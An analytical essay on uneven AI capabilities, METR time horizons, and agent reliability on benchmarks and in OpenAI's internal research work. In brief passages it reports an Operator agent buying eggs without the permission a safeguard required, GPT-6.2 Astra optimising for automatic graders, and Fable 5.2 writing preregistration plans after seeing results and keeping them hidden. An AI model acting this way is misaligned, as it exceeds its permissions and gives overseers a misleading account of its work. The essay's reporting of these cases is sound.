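At the end of 2025, the standard example of a weak spot was reading analog clocks. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* compared a Google model's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with results from ClockBench, a clock-reading test. The best model read 50.1% of the clocks correctly, compared with 90.1% for people.

That gap was measured only once, so it cannot show a trend. The survey reports two measurements for another weak area, operating an ordinary computer. On OSWorld, a benchmark of real computer tasks across several operating systems, agents' accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human accuracy. That is a rise from about a sixth of the human success rate to more than nine-tenths of it. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so these figures are a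 baseline from around the end of 2025 and do not describe the models of December 2026.

Performance was weaker still at handling physical objects. Stanford HAI put robots' success rate on real household tasks at 12%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks it had not been trained for (reprinted in Zvi's newsletter *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). On RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 beat the other leading general models and most systems built specifically for robots.

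This is a real gain in a weak area, but it is measured against other machines, so it doesn't show how far the model still is from human performance. Success in simulation may also overstate how well robots perform in the real world. In the Stanford survey, robots completed 89.4% of tasks in one software simulation, compared with 12% in real homes.

Some of the evidence comes from users who give each new model the same awkward task. Ethan Mollick had asked several earlier models for an isochrone map, which shows how far a traveller can get from a city in a given time. Making one requires researching thousands of possible trips and making many small decisions, such as how long to allow for getting to an airport. No earlier model had produced anything halfway useful. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 worked on the map for several hours, delegated parts of the research to other models, and retrieved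 more than 2,200 specific flights along with rail timetables. Mollick reports improvement on every task in the trials in One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos*. One user's choice of tasks is not a random sample, but a model that improved only in its strong areas would probably not have left that impression.

Performance on weak tasks can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted, a weakness Zvi had thought developers had already overcome. Most of the reactions Zvi gathered were negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make the new models pleasant to work with.

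Zvi also found Astra very good at producing whatever an automatic grader would rate highly. If that is right, the same training may have made the model better at hard, checkable problems and worse at understanding ordinary requests. In the table's terms, its floor would have fallen and its spread grown. This is a commentator's judgment without a controlled comparison, and some users liked the model. But it is a reason not to assume that the next release will have a higher floor just because floors have risen across the industry.

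### Fewer tests are left below human level

The best evidence that models are running out of tasks on which people beat them is a chart in the Stanford survey. It shows the best model's score each year as a percentage of the human score on 11 benchmarks, so 105% means the model scored 5% higher than people. By the end of 2025, models had matched or passed people on long-running tests such as image classification, and had reached or approached the human score on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics. The survey named only OSWorld and the software repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified as tests on which models were still behind. The best result on SWE-bench Verified had risen from about 60% to nearly 100% in a single year.

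The chart is less informative about any one model, because it shows only the best model's score on each test. If one model is well above people in mathematics but below them at using a computer, and a rival has the opposite strengths, the chart will show above-human performance in both. A company that pays for only one of these models will still get below-human performance in one of the two areas.

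The choice of tests matters even more. Stanford HAI cautions that the chart covers tasks suited to structured evaluation and may miss much of what real use requires. Clock reading is not one of the 11 tasks. Including it would have added a line at 56% of human level in the year most of the others reached 100%.

Researchers also tend to abandon a test once models get nearly everything right, then write a harder one around whatever models still get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, was designed to be hard for AI and favourable to human experts, and the leading models gained 30 percentage points on it within a year. A reader who follows the same 11 tests for a decade will therefore see weaknesses disappear one by one, even though the newest tests will always show plenty. Neither group of tests is a fair sample of what people do all day. A fixed list of tasks, drawn from actual work before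 anyone knows how models will do on them, would be better.

The chart can't show whether the spread is falling either, because maximum scores limit the values it plots, as they limit the jaggedness index. A model that read every clock correctly, for example, would score only 111% of the human level. The lines therefore bunch together just above 100%, whatever is happening to the underlying abilities.

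### Checkable tasks and tasks that need judgment

The usual benchmarks leave out a large part of ordinary work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks whose results are easy to verify. In a workplace, one task often depends on another, and on other people. It may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well. If models are improving quickly at benchmark-style tasks and slowly at these messier ones, the gap is growing, and the usual benchmarks would not show it.

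METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to look at both sorts in its update of 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents results for public models on skills that matter for automating AI research. Most of the tasks have checkable answers, and METR rates their difficulty by how long they take a skilled person. On these tasks, the length that the leading models can manage has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

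METR also added a few tasks on which no program can check the answer. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR to use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Nobody can test a philosophical argument by running it, so scoring one requires weighing the reasons. Choosing a research direction requires similar judgment, since the results may take months to come in.

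Models did improve at designing evaluations. METR had rated their performance "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and it rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is in slight tension with the finding that no design was useful, but both can be true if a design can be competent without being worth METR's time. Progress in a weak skill can be missed when the only measure is whether the result is good enough to use. A count of useful designs would presumably have been zero in both years, whereas the graded rating showed a substantial gain.

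We can be fairly confident from the results that there was a large gap between the checkable tasks and the judgment tasks in November 2026, and that the models' level on at least one judgment task had risen over the year. It is much harder to tell whether the gap had widened, because METR measured the two kinds of task in different units. A doubling every 3.6 months amounts to a tenfold increase in hours over a year, which can't be compared directly with a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above".

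Even when strong and weak tasks are measured in the same unit, whether the gap is narrowing can depend on whether it is calculated as a difference or a ratio. For example, a model might handle coding tasks that are ten hours long but research planning tasks that are only ten minutes long. If both figures grow tenfold in a year, to 100 hours and 100 minutes, the difference grows from just under ten hours to about 98 hours, while the ratio stays at 60 to 1. Both calculations are valid, so a claim that the gap is growing needs to specify which one it uses.

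METR's judgment results have other limits. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, and that there are too few judgment tasks to support a forecast. Small samples make a result of zero hard to interpret. If staff had rejected ten designs out of ten, for example, a true success rate of one in four would still be just about possible. It would also help to know how many proposals from human researchers the same staff would reject, since most research ideas fail, whoever has them. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

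*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton study of reliability, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. A growing gap is plausible because reinforcement learning works best where software can score the result, but METR's figures do not yet demonstrate one.

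Records of real work are a second source of evidence. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the need for mechanical scoring has pushed benchmarks towards cut-and-dried tasks, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show results on real work falling further behind what the charts predict. Some of this evidence bears directly on unevenness, because the same models do much better on tidy tasks than on messy ones. OpenAI reported the same pattern for the tasks its own employees assign. But the widening gap Naam describes is between real work and forecasts, and it can grow because the forecasts were too steep, even if models are improving at tidy and messy tasks at the same rate.

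Models also do not always do better on checkable tasks than on uncheckable ones. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks involving writing code for the systems that run finished models. Although code is generally considered checkable, some of it evidently has to fit into large existing systems in ways that are hard to get right, so "checkable" is too broad a label for what models do well.

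### What goes wrong for an expert user

Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2, described in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), are more useful than scored tests for showing what a failure of judgment looks like. Mollick defines artificial general intelligence as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. By that definition, Mollick considers Fable 5.2 almost there, or "Jagged AGI", and argues that its remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors or invented facts.

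Several of the trials went very well. Mollick asked Fable to turn a small keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. There were apparently no public instructions for this, so the model read the code of two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six playable games on the first attempt. Mollick also asked it to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning, then read the public agendas of 201 governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. The model estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick stopped it before it could try to run the business,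 so the trial doesn't show whether it could manage one.

The failures came in work that depends on taste. Mollick asked Fable for an engaging version of a notoriously hard literature course, with 6,000 pages of reading, that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable first produced a 15-week course website with tests, which was accurate but joyless. Told to make something beautiful, it built a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident interpretations of poems that did not take into account what Auden had said about them. Mollick found no major factual errors in the final version, and Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but it had not identified any of them itself.

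A research project went wrong in a similar way. Fable found that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its registration fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records showed no comparable change in business activity, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little. Mollick rated the paper above what second-year doctoral students usually produce, but it was unpublishable at 182 pages. When other models criticised the drafts, Fable added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

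One failure in this project does not fit the claim that simple errors are over. Mollick had asked Fable to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to the methods before looking at the results. Fable wrote plans but kept them inside the project, and it wrote some of them after earlier results were in. It failed to follow a plain instruction, which is not a matter of taste, and a reader who saw only the finished paper might never have found out. Models also still usually got the tyre-shop version of the car-wash question wrong in July 2026, which is another reason to doubt that simple errors had vanished by the autumn, although Fable 5.2 is newer than those models.

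These trials come from one expert, Mollick, who chose the tasks and made the comparisons with students from memory. Mollick seems to have run each task once, so a dull website could reflect a lasting weakness or an unlucky attempt. The requests were also vague, and Mollick wonders whether the dull first version reflected a difference in taste, an unclear request or a weakness in the model, admitting that it is sometimes hard to tell. A human designer given the same brief might well have produced something Mollick disliked, though perhaps after asking a few questions.

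The trials do show how the meaning of the label has changed. When Mollick first used "Jagged AGI" in April 2025, about OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, it meant a system that was superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but still unreliable in others, according to the passage Willison quotes. Nineteen months later, it describes a system that can take on months' worth of research after a single request from an expert, who then has to spot its faults. Performance on the weakest tasks improved greatly in that time, but the term stayed the same because there was still a gap.

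### Whether one weak step can hold up a whole job

The writer Tomas Pueyo argues that rising ability will eventually make unevenness irrelevant. The argument needs three premises:

1. Human ability at most tasks stays roughly where it is.
2. Models keep improving at every task that matters, including the ones they are worst at.
3. Once a model does a task better than people, nobody who needs the task done has a reason to care that it is even better at something else.

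Models will therefore eventually be better than people at everything that matters, though they may still be much stronger at some tasks than at others.

Pueyo's argument does not require the gap between strong and weak tasks to narrow. Suppose a model is 2 points above the human level on its strong tasks and gains 2 points a year, while on its weak tasks it is 1 point below the human level and gains only 0.5 points a year. After two years it is 6 points above the human level on the strong tasks and has reached the human level on the weak ones, so the gap has doubled from 3 points to 6. Evidence that the gap between coding and judgment is widening therefore does not count against the argument, though evidence that models had stopped improving on their weak tasks would.

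So the second premise is the one to test, and the evidence for it is mixed. Computer use, robot control and the design of evaluations have all improved. But scores for long-term memory storage stayed at zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5, both now old models, and an ability won't reach the human level if it doesn't improve.

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because people can use models too. A model that works alone has to compete with a person who has the same model. As long as the person adds something to at least one step, the pair will do better. So the level at which unevenness stops mattering is somewhat higher than an unaided person's ability.

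Mollick replies to the third premise. Tasks are usually parts of a longer process, and he argues in One Useful Thing that an AI that fails at one critical part cannot automate the whole process, even if it is far better than people at the other parts.

Once a model is very strong at most of a job, further progress on that job depends almost entirely on the tasks it does worst. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, nine for research and drafting and one for deciding what is worth keeping, and a model can do only the research and drafting. If the model does that part ten times as fast as a person, the job takes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 hours, which is about 5.3 times as fast. If it does that part a hundred times as fast, the job takes 1.09 hours, which is about 9.2 times as fast. No further improvement in research and drafting can make the job more than 10 times as fast. But if the model also became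 good enough at judgment to halve the last hour, the job would take 0.59 hours, or about 17 times as fast.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Pueyo is arguing about the eventual outcome and Mollick about the period before it. Mollick does not treat the present phase as permanent either. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, quotes Mollick wondering, "a bit anxiously", how long it will last. Mollick's idea that companies concentrate on whatever is holding a system back also supports the second premise, since it implies that the worst bottlenecks will get the most attention.

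Pueyo disagrees with Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan mainly about bottlenecks that have nothing to do with a model's ability. Better models will speed up a step that is slow because models judge research designs badly, but even a model that outdoes every human expert will have to wait if a drug trial needs patients. Kapoor and colleagues think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities, although they expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly. Pueyo's argument looks fairly strong for jobs that consist mostly of work at a computer, but it is much weaker for jobs that depend on other people's consent or on slow physical processes.

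Checking is a bottleneck that can grow as models improve. Mollick spent less than an hour on the company-fee paper, which would have taken people months, but nobody, including Mollick, has fully checked its results. The calculation above held the human part of the job at one hour. If a stronger model wrote ten such papers in a day, people would have ten times as much to check, unless they were willing to leave the checking to a model as well.

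## Whether models are becoming more reliable over time

How much people need to check a model's work depends on how often it fails and on whether anyone can tell which results are wrong. Language models can fail less often without their errors becoming easier to spot. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Lexin Zhou and co-authors compared successive models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open-source BLOOM. They gave the models tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions, rated each item by how hard people find it, and sorted the replies into correct, wrong and evasive.

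Larger models, and models with more training in following instructions, gave more correct answers. They also declined far fewer questions, and many of the answers they gave instead were wrong. Suppose an older model gets 40 questions in 100 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 40, while its successor gets 60 right, gets 38 wrong and declines two. The share of all questions answered correctly rises from 40% to 60%, but the share of attempted questions answered correctly falls from 67% to 61%. The models also made mistakes on questions that people find easy, so a user couldn't avoid errors by asking only simple questions.

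Those models are now several generations old. Later ones fail at simple tasks much less often, but METR (2026) reported in a March note on its statistical methods that leading models still occasionally failed tasks that should be very easy.

### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

The Princeton study compares capability and reliability most directly. In the February 2026 version, Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models released over 18 months. Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability improved only modestly. In the ICML version, they again concluded that models had become far more capable in two years but only slightly more reliable, so the main finding does not depend on the faulty consistency formula in the earlier version. Neither version covers the models of autumn 2026.

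Reliability improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA. One plausible reason is that a customer-service agent in τ-bench works with a fixed set of tools and rules, while an agent answering a GAIA question may need almost any website or file. But the τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, so a few of them could account for much of the difference.

On GAIA, calibration improved while discrimination got worse. Calibration can improve even when discrimination does not. If an agent always reports 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 40 points to 10, but the agent is no better at identifying which of its answers are wrong. Discrimination may even fall as agents improve, because the failures that are easiest to recognise, such as a file that would not open, may be the first to disappear.

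Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. That may be partly an effect of the measure, because a small model that never solves the hardest tasks scores full marks for consistency on them, while a larger model that solves them half the time scores zero. The finding is therefore a poor reason to choose a smaller model, though it is a good reason not to assume that a larger one will behave more predictably.

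The comparison between the two trends is also limited because both scores run from 0 to 1, and a score that starts high cannot rise much. For example, most models were already close to the maximum on the test with simulated tool faults, so that part of the reliability score could barely improve.

A newer agent can fail less often even if its remaining failures are just as scattered and hard to foresee. If accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the agent fails a quarter as often, and its users will notice. The severity of the failures matters too. Rabanser and colleagues recall that in 2025 a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought some for $31.43 without permission, although a safeguard was supposed to make it ask first. A lower failure rate would make such purchases rarer but wouldn't reduce the cost of each one.

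### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizons measure how quickly the failure rate is falling. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. That length indicates how hard the task is, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

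Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The set it used until the autumn of 2026 had about 230, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. METR paid professionals to attempt most of them and took the geometric mean of the successful times. It estimated the rest. Each model then attempted each task several times, typically eight, and a program fitted a curve to the results:

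p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. Setting p to 80% gives

80% horizon = h × 0.25^(1/b).

Two models with the same 50% horizon can be very different to work with. If h is eight hours, the 80% horizon is two hours when b is 1 and 30 minutes when b is 0.5. Someone who can discard half the results would see little difference, but someone who can tolerate only one failure in five could give the model with the higher b tasks four times as long.

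In May 2026, Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph with a 50% threshold does not address reliable performance at all, and that METR had published nothing at 95% or 99%. METR's reason is that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Marcus is right that an employer cannot use a 50% horizon to decide what to delegate without checks. The 80% horizon is more useful for that, and it has also grown quickly.

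### Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons

METR's figures for GPT-5 appear in tdo's (2025) forum post *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's March note gives 11 hours 59 minutes at 50%, and its calculations imply about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. For Claude Mythos Preview, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives roughly 16 hours at 50%, and Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives four hours at 80%.

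| Model | METR's result published | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min | About 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | About 16 h | About 4 h | About 4 |

The 80% horizon barely moved between the first two models and then grew about ninefold in roughly five months. Some of that growth came from changes in method. METR switched to a larger task set in January 2026, and in March it corrected a mistake that had lowered every model's 80% horizon, so the first two ratios are somewhat too high. The last ratio may be too low, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that task set. Developers have since released stronger models.

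In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Longer tasks have more steps, and any of them can go fatally wrong. The chance of success on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. Success is 80% when t is 0.32h, so this simple theory predicts that the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon.

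Every ratio in the table is larger than that, which suggests that agents are even less dependable on short tasks than Ord's theory implies. For Opus 4.6, a constant chance of failure would mean failing 1.4% of 15-minute tasks, while METR's fitted curve gives 9%. The difference grows at higher success thresholds. Extending METR's curve gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, while extending Ord's gives about ten minutes. Nobody has measured either horizon, and such a large disagreement is a good reason not to estimate a 99% horizon from a curve fitted to other success rates.

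But a large ratio does not necessarily mean that an agent is inconsistent, because two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. An agent could solve the same 80% of one-hour tasks and the same half of ten-hour tasks on every attempt, and fail the rest every time. Its ratio would be 10 even though its results never varied.

Differences between tasks raise the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, even if Ord is right about each task separately. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each half. Over the whole set, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. Mixing tasks with different constant failure rates can never bring the ratio below 3.1.

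In METR's data, GPT-5's success varied both between tasks and between attempts at the same task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the apparent randomness at the 50% horizon therefore came from differences between tasks.

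### How much the curve depends on easy tasks

A few failures on very short tasks can change both the 50% and 80% horizons of a model. METR's curve puts the success rate on short tasks close to 100%, which makes even one failure there extremely improbable, so the fitting program flattens the whole curve. A flatter curve has a lower 80% horizon and, for a model near the limit of the task set, a higher 50% horizon.

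METR tested this by pretending that Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was better than the real one, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours.

Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Some tasks listed as short are therefore actually long, and a model that fails them looks unreliable at short tasks. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the times, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise.

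| Treatment of Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min | About 10 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 h | Just over 2 h | About 4.5 |
| Correction for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 |
| The same correction, with one value of b for all models | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 5.2 |

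METR warns against relying on the exact corrected values, since adding a similar amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the 50% horizon. Still, each change brings the ratio closer to Ord's 3.1. The models did fail short tasks, but perhaps half of their apparent weakness on them comes from how it was measured.

The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public optimisation problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Lee reported in April that the official confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

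### What faster growth means for a single task

Growth rates are more dependable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

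The trend could still be biased if METR happened to give its longest tasks to its most skilled people. Those tasks would then look shorter relative to the others than they should, and the growth rate would be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the necessary data.

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023, or roughly sevenfold growth in a year. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months on a new set of harder tasks, or tenfold growth in a year, and the best public models reached 27 hours at 50%. Both rates are very fast, but the difference between them is weak evidence that progress has sped up, because they come from different tasks and models.

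METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates and expects the same at higher thresholds. If so, models are becoming more reliable on any particular task, but less quickly than horizon growth might suggest. Under METR's formula, the odds of failure on a task of length t are (t/h)^b, where h is the 50% horizon, so each doubling of h divides the odds by 2^b. Reducing the failure rate from 10% to 1% requires dividing the odds by 11, which takes about three and a half doublings if b is 1, or a little over a year at the November rate. If b is 0.6, roughly the value for Opus 4.6, it takes almost six doublings, or 21 months.

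In that time, the length of task a model can complete with 50% success would have grown more than fiftyfold. This could explain why people who watch what models can sometimes do and people who depend on them every day disagree about the pace of progress. The calculation assumes b stays the same, but the Mythos Preview figures suggest it may be rising, which would make failures on short tasks disappear sooner.

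### Records from OpenAI's own research

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, so they can't show how often agents succeed at the work people actually give them. In November 2026, OpenAI published data on this for its own research staff. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours.

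Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Some of the figures below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
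| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

The rise from 23% to 46% may partly reflect changes in which tasks OpenAI's staff chose to delegate as the models improved. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and neither rate changes. If staff delegate equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 52%. If they then shift to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it rises to 68%.

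There is some evidence that use has shifted toward the work agents do best. In its September report, OpenAI measured how much text agents produced for each kind of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and had grown by August, but technical help and the monitoring of runs had also increased notably, and those two had the highest success rates in November. OpenAI also reported that researchers were giving agents more high-level work, which would lower success rates. A researcher who trusts an agent more may also give it a harder three-hour task than before. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was larger. OpenAI could find out by giving each new model the same sample of requests from March.

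Reported success rates also depend on how success is defined. For the September report, an AI agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. If those cases were failures more often than the rest, the published rates are too high. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention, so a success rate that includes assisted work is weak evidence of whether an agent can work alone. The November figures count only unaided success. Even then, TechRadar notes, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix.

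OpenAI's researchers nevertheless value these agents highly. To keep them for three months, they said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Agents that fail half the time can be worth that much if a failure does little harm and someone notices it. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, which makes it easy to discard failed attempts but leaves less time to inspect each result.

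### Whether workplace horizons lag far behind

Naam argues, largely from these records and similar ones from Google, that real work lags behind the charts. By Naam's calculation, agents inside OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and agents inside Google on tasks of about nine. Estimates based on benchmarks are almost nine hours for OpenAI (33 times longer) and about six hours for Google (41 times longer). Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Hanania used Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited METR's exponential trend as evidence that transformative AI was close.

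METR had already warned of much of this gap. It based its task times on skilled people who were new to the project, and someone who knew the code might finish much faster. Naam accepts that this alone could make a tenfold difference, which would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold and the 41-fold gap to about fourfold. METR had also found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Either effect could plausibly account for the rest.

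The benchmark figures are also estimates. Naam did not have METR measurements of the models that OpenAI and Google were using, so the figures of nine and six hours come from a rule of thumb that links Epoch AI's general capability index to time horizons. METR measured four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. OpenAI's agents in October were probably stronger than Mythos Preview, so a direct comparison would show a gap of more than 15 times, though not necessarily 33 times.

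The gap between benchmarks and real work also depends heavily on the success threshold. If the tasks in OpenAI's two groups typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the October success rates imply a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes under METR's formula. The best public models reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks, 12 times as long. Adjusting for a tenfold difference in familiarity removes almost all of this gap. On these rough figures, results on benchmarks and in real work differ mainly in how often agents fail at short tasks.

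Some short requests fail for reasons that have little to do with the agent. If one request in ten is too vague or impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and the measured 80% horizon drops sharply. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for broken tools, but had to estimate how common they were. Vague requests are also a normal part of office work, and an agent that fails to ask what its user meant is unreliable in a way that matters to the user. The result is therefore still useful, although vague requests are a good reason to distrust a comparison with tasks that METR designed to be clear.

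The slow growth that Naam describes is harder to assess. The same rough calculation gives OpenAI's agents a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March, which means it grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon seems to have grown far less, from about 13 minutes to 16, which agrees with Naam. But both 80% figures are extrapolated far below the two-hour tasks they are based on. If the October success rates had been 47% and 34% instead of 46% and 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 25 minutes instead of 16. Naam's estimate is more reliable than this one because Naam could draw on OpenAI's results for several other task lengths. Changes in what staff delegate could still distort it, because harder requests would hide improvement at every length.

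The rate of growth matters more than the present 33-fold gap, which is only about five doublings. If agents' 80% horizon at work doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's benchmark horizon does, it would reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months. At the five-month rate that OpenAI's 50% figures suggest, it would take a little over two years. If agents' reliability on short tasks is improving as slowly as Naam believes, reaching that level would take much longer, and people would have to keep checking even small pieces of work long after models could finish large ones.

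## How people infer a model's ability from the results they see

Someone who sees an AI system make a mistake has to decide what the mistake reveals about the rest of its work. Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be broadly capable or weak, and then sees it misread a clock. One might assume that broadly capable people misread a clock 2% of the time and weak ones 50% of the time. If the same rates hold for AI systems, the probability that this one is capable falls to

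(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.50) ≈ 4%.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. But if capable systems are uneven and also misread half of all clocks, 0.50 replaces 0.02 and the probability stays at 50%, so the observer learns nothing from the mistake. An observer who gives the two assumptions equal weight would expect a capable system to fail 26% of the time, and would lower the probability to 34%.

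The arithmetic is correct in all three cases. The answers differ because the observer makes different assumptions about how skills go together. The human assumption was very wrong for clocks at the end of 2025, when even the best model on the ClockBench test misread about half of them.

The same assumption can make an observer too optimistic after a success. Suppose a capable person solves a certain olympiad problem 40% of the time and a weak one 1% of the time. A single solution raises the probability that the person is capable from 50% to 98%. If AI systems that are weak at everyday work solve the problem just as often as capable ones, the probability that a system is capable again stays at 50%.

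The strong correlations between models' benchmark scores do not support the human assumption, because they show only how models perform relative to one another, not weaknesses that all the leading models share.

### Trust in machines after they make mistakes

Psychologists studied reactions to machine errors long before chatbots. Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that people quickly lost trust in an automated decision aid after seeing it make a mistake, according to *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of tutoring. In 2006, Madhavan and colleagues reported that operators trusted automated aids less when the aids failed on tasks the operators found easy. The clock calculation would predict this for anyone who judges machines as they judge people.

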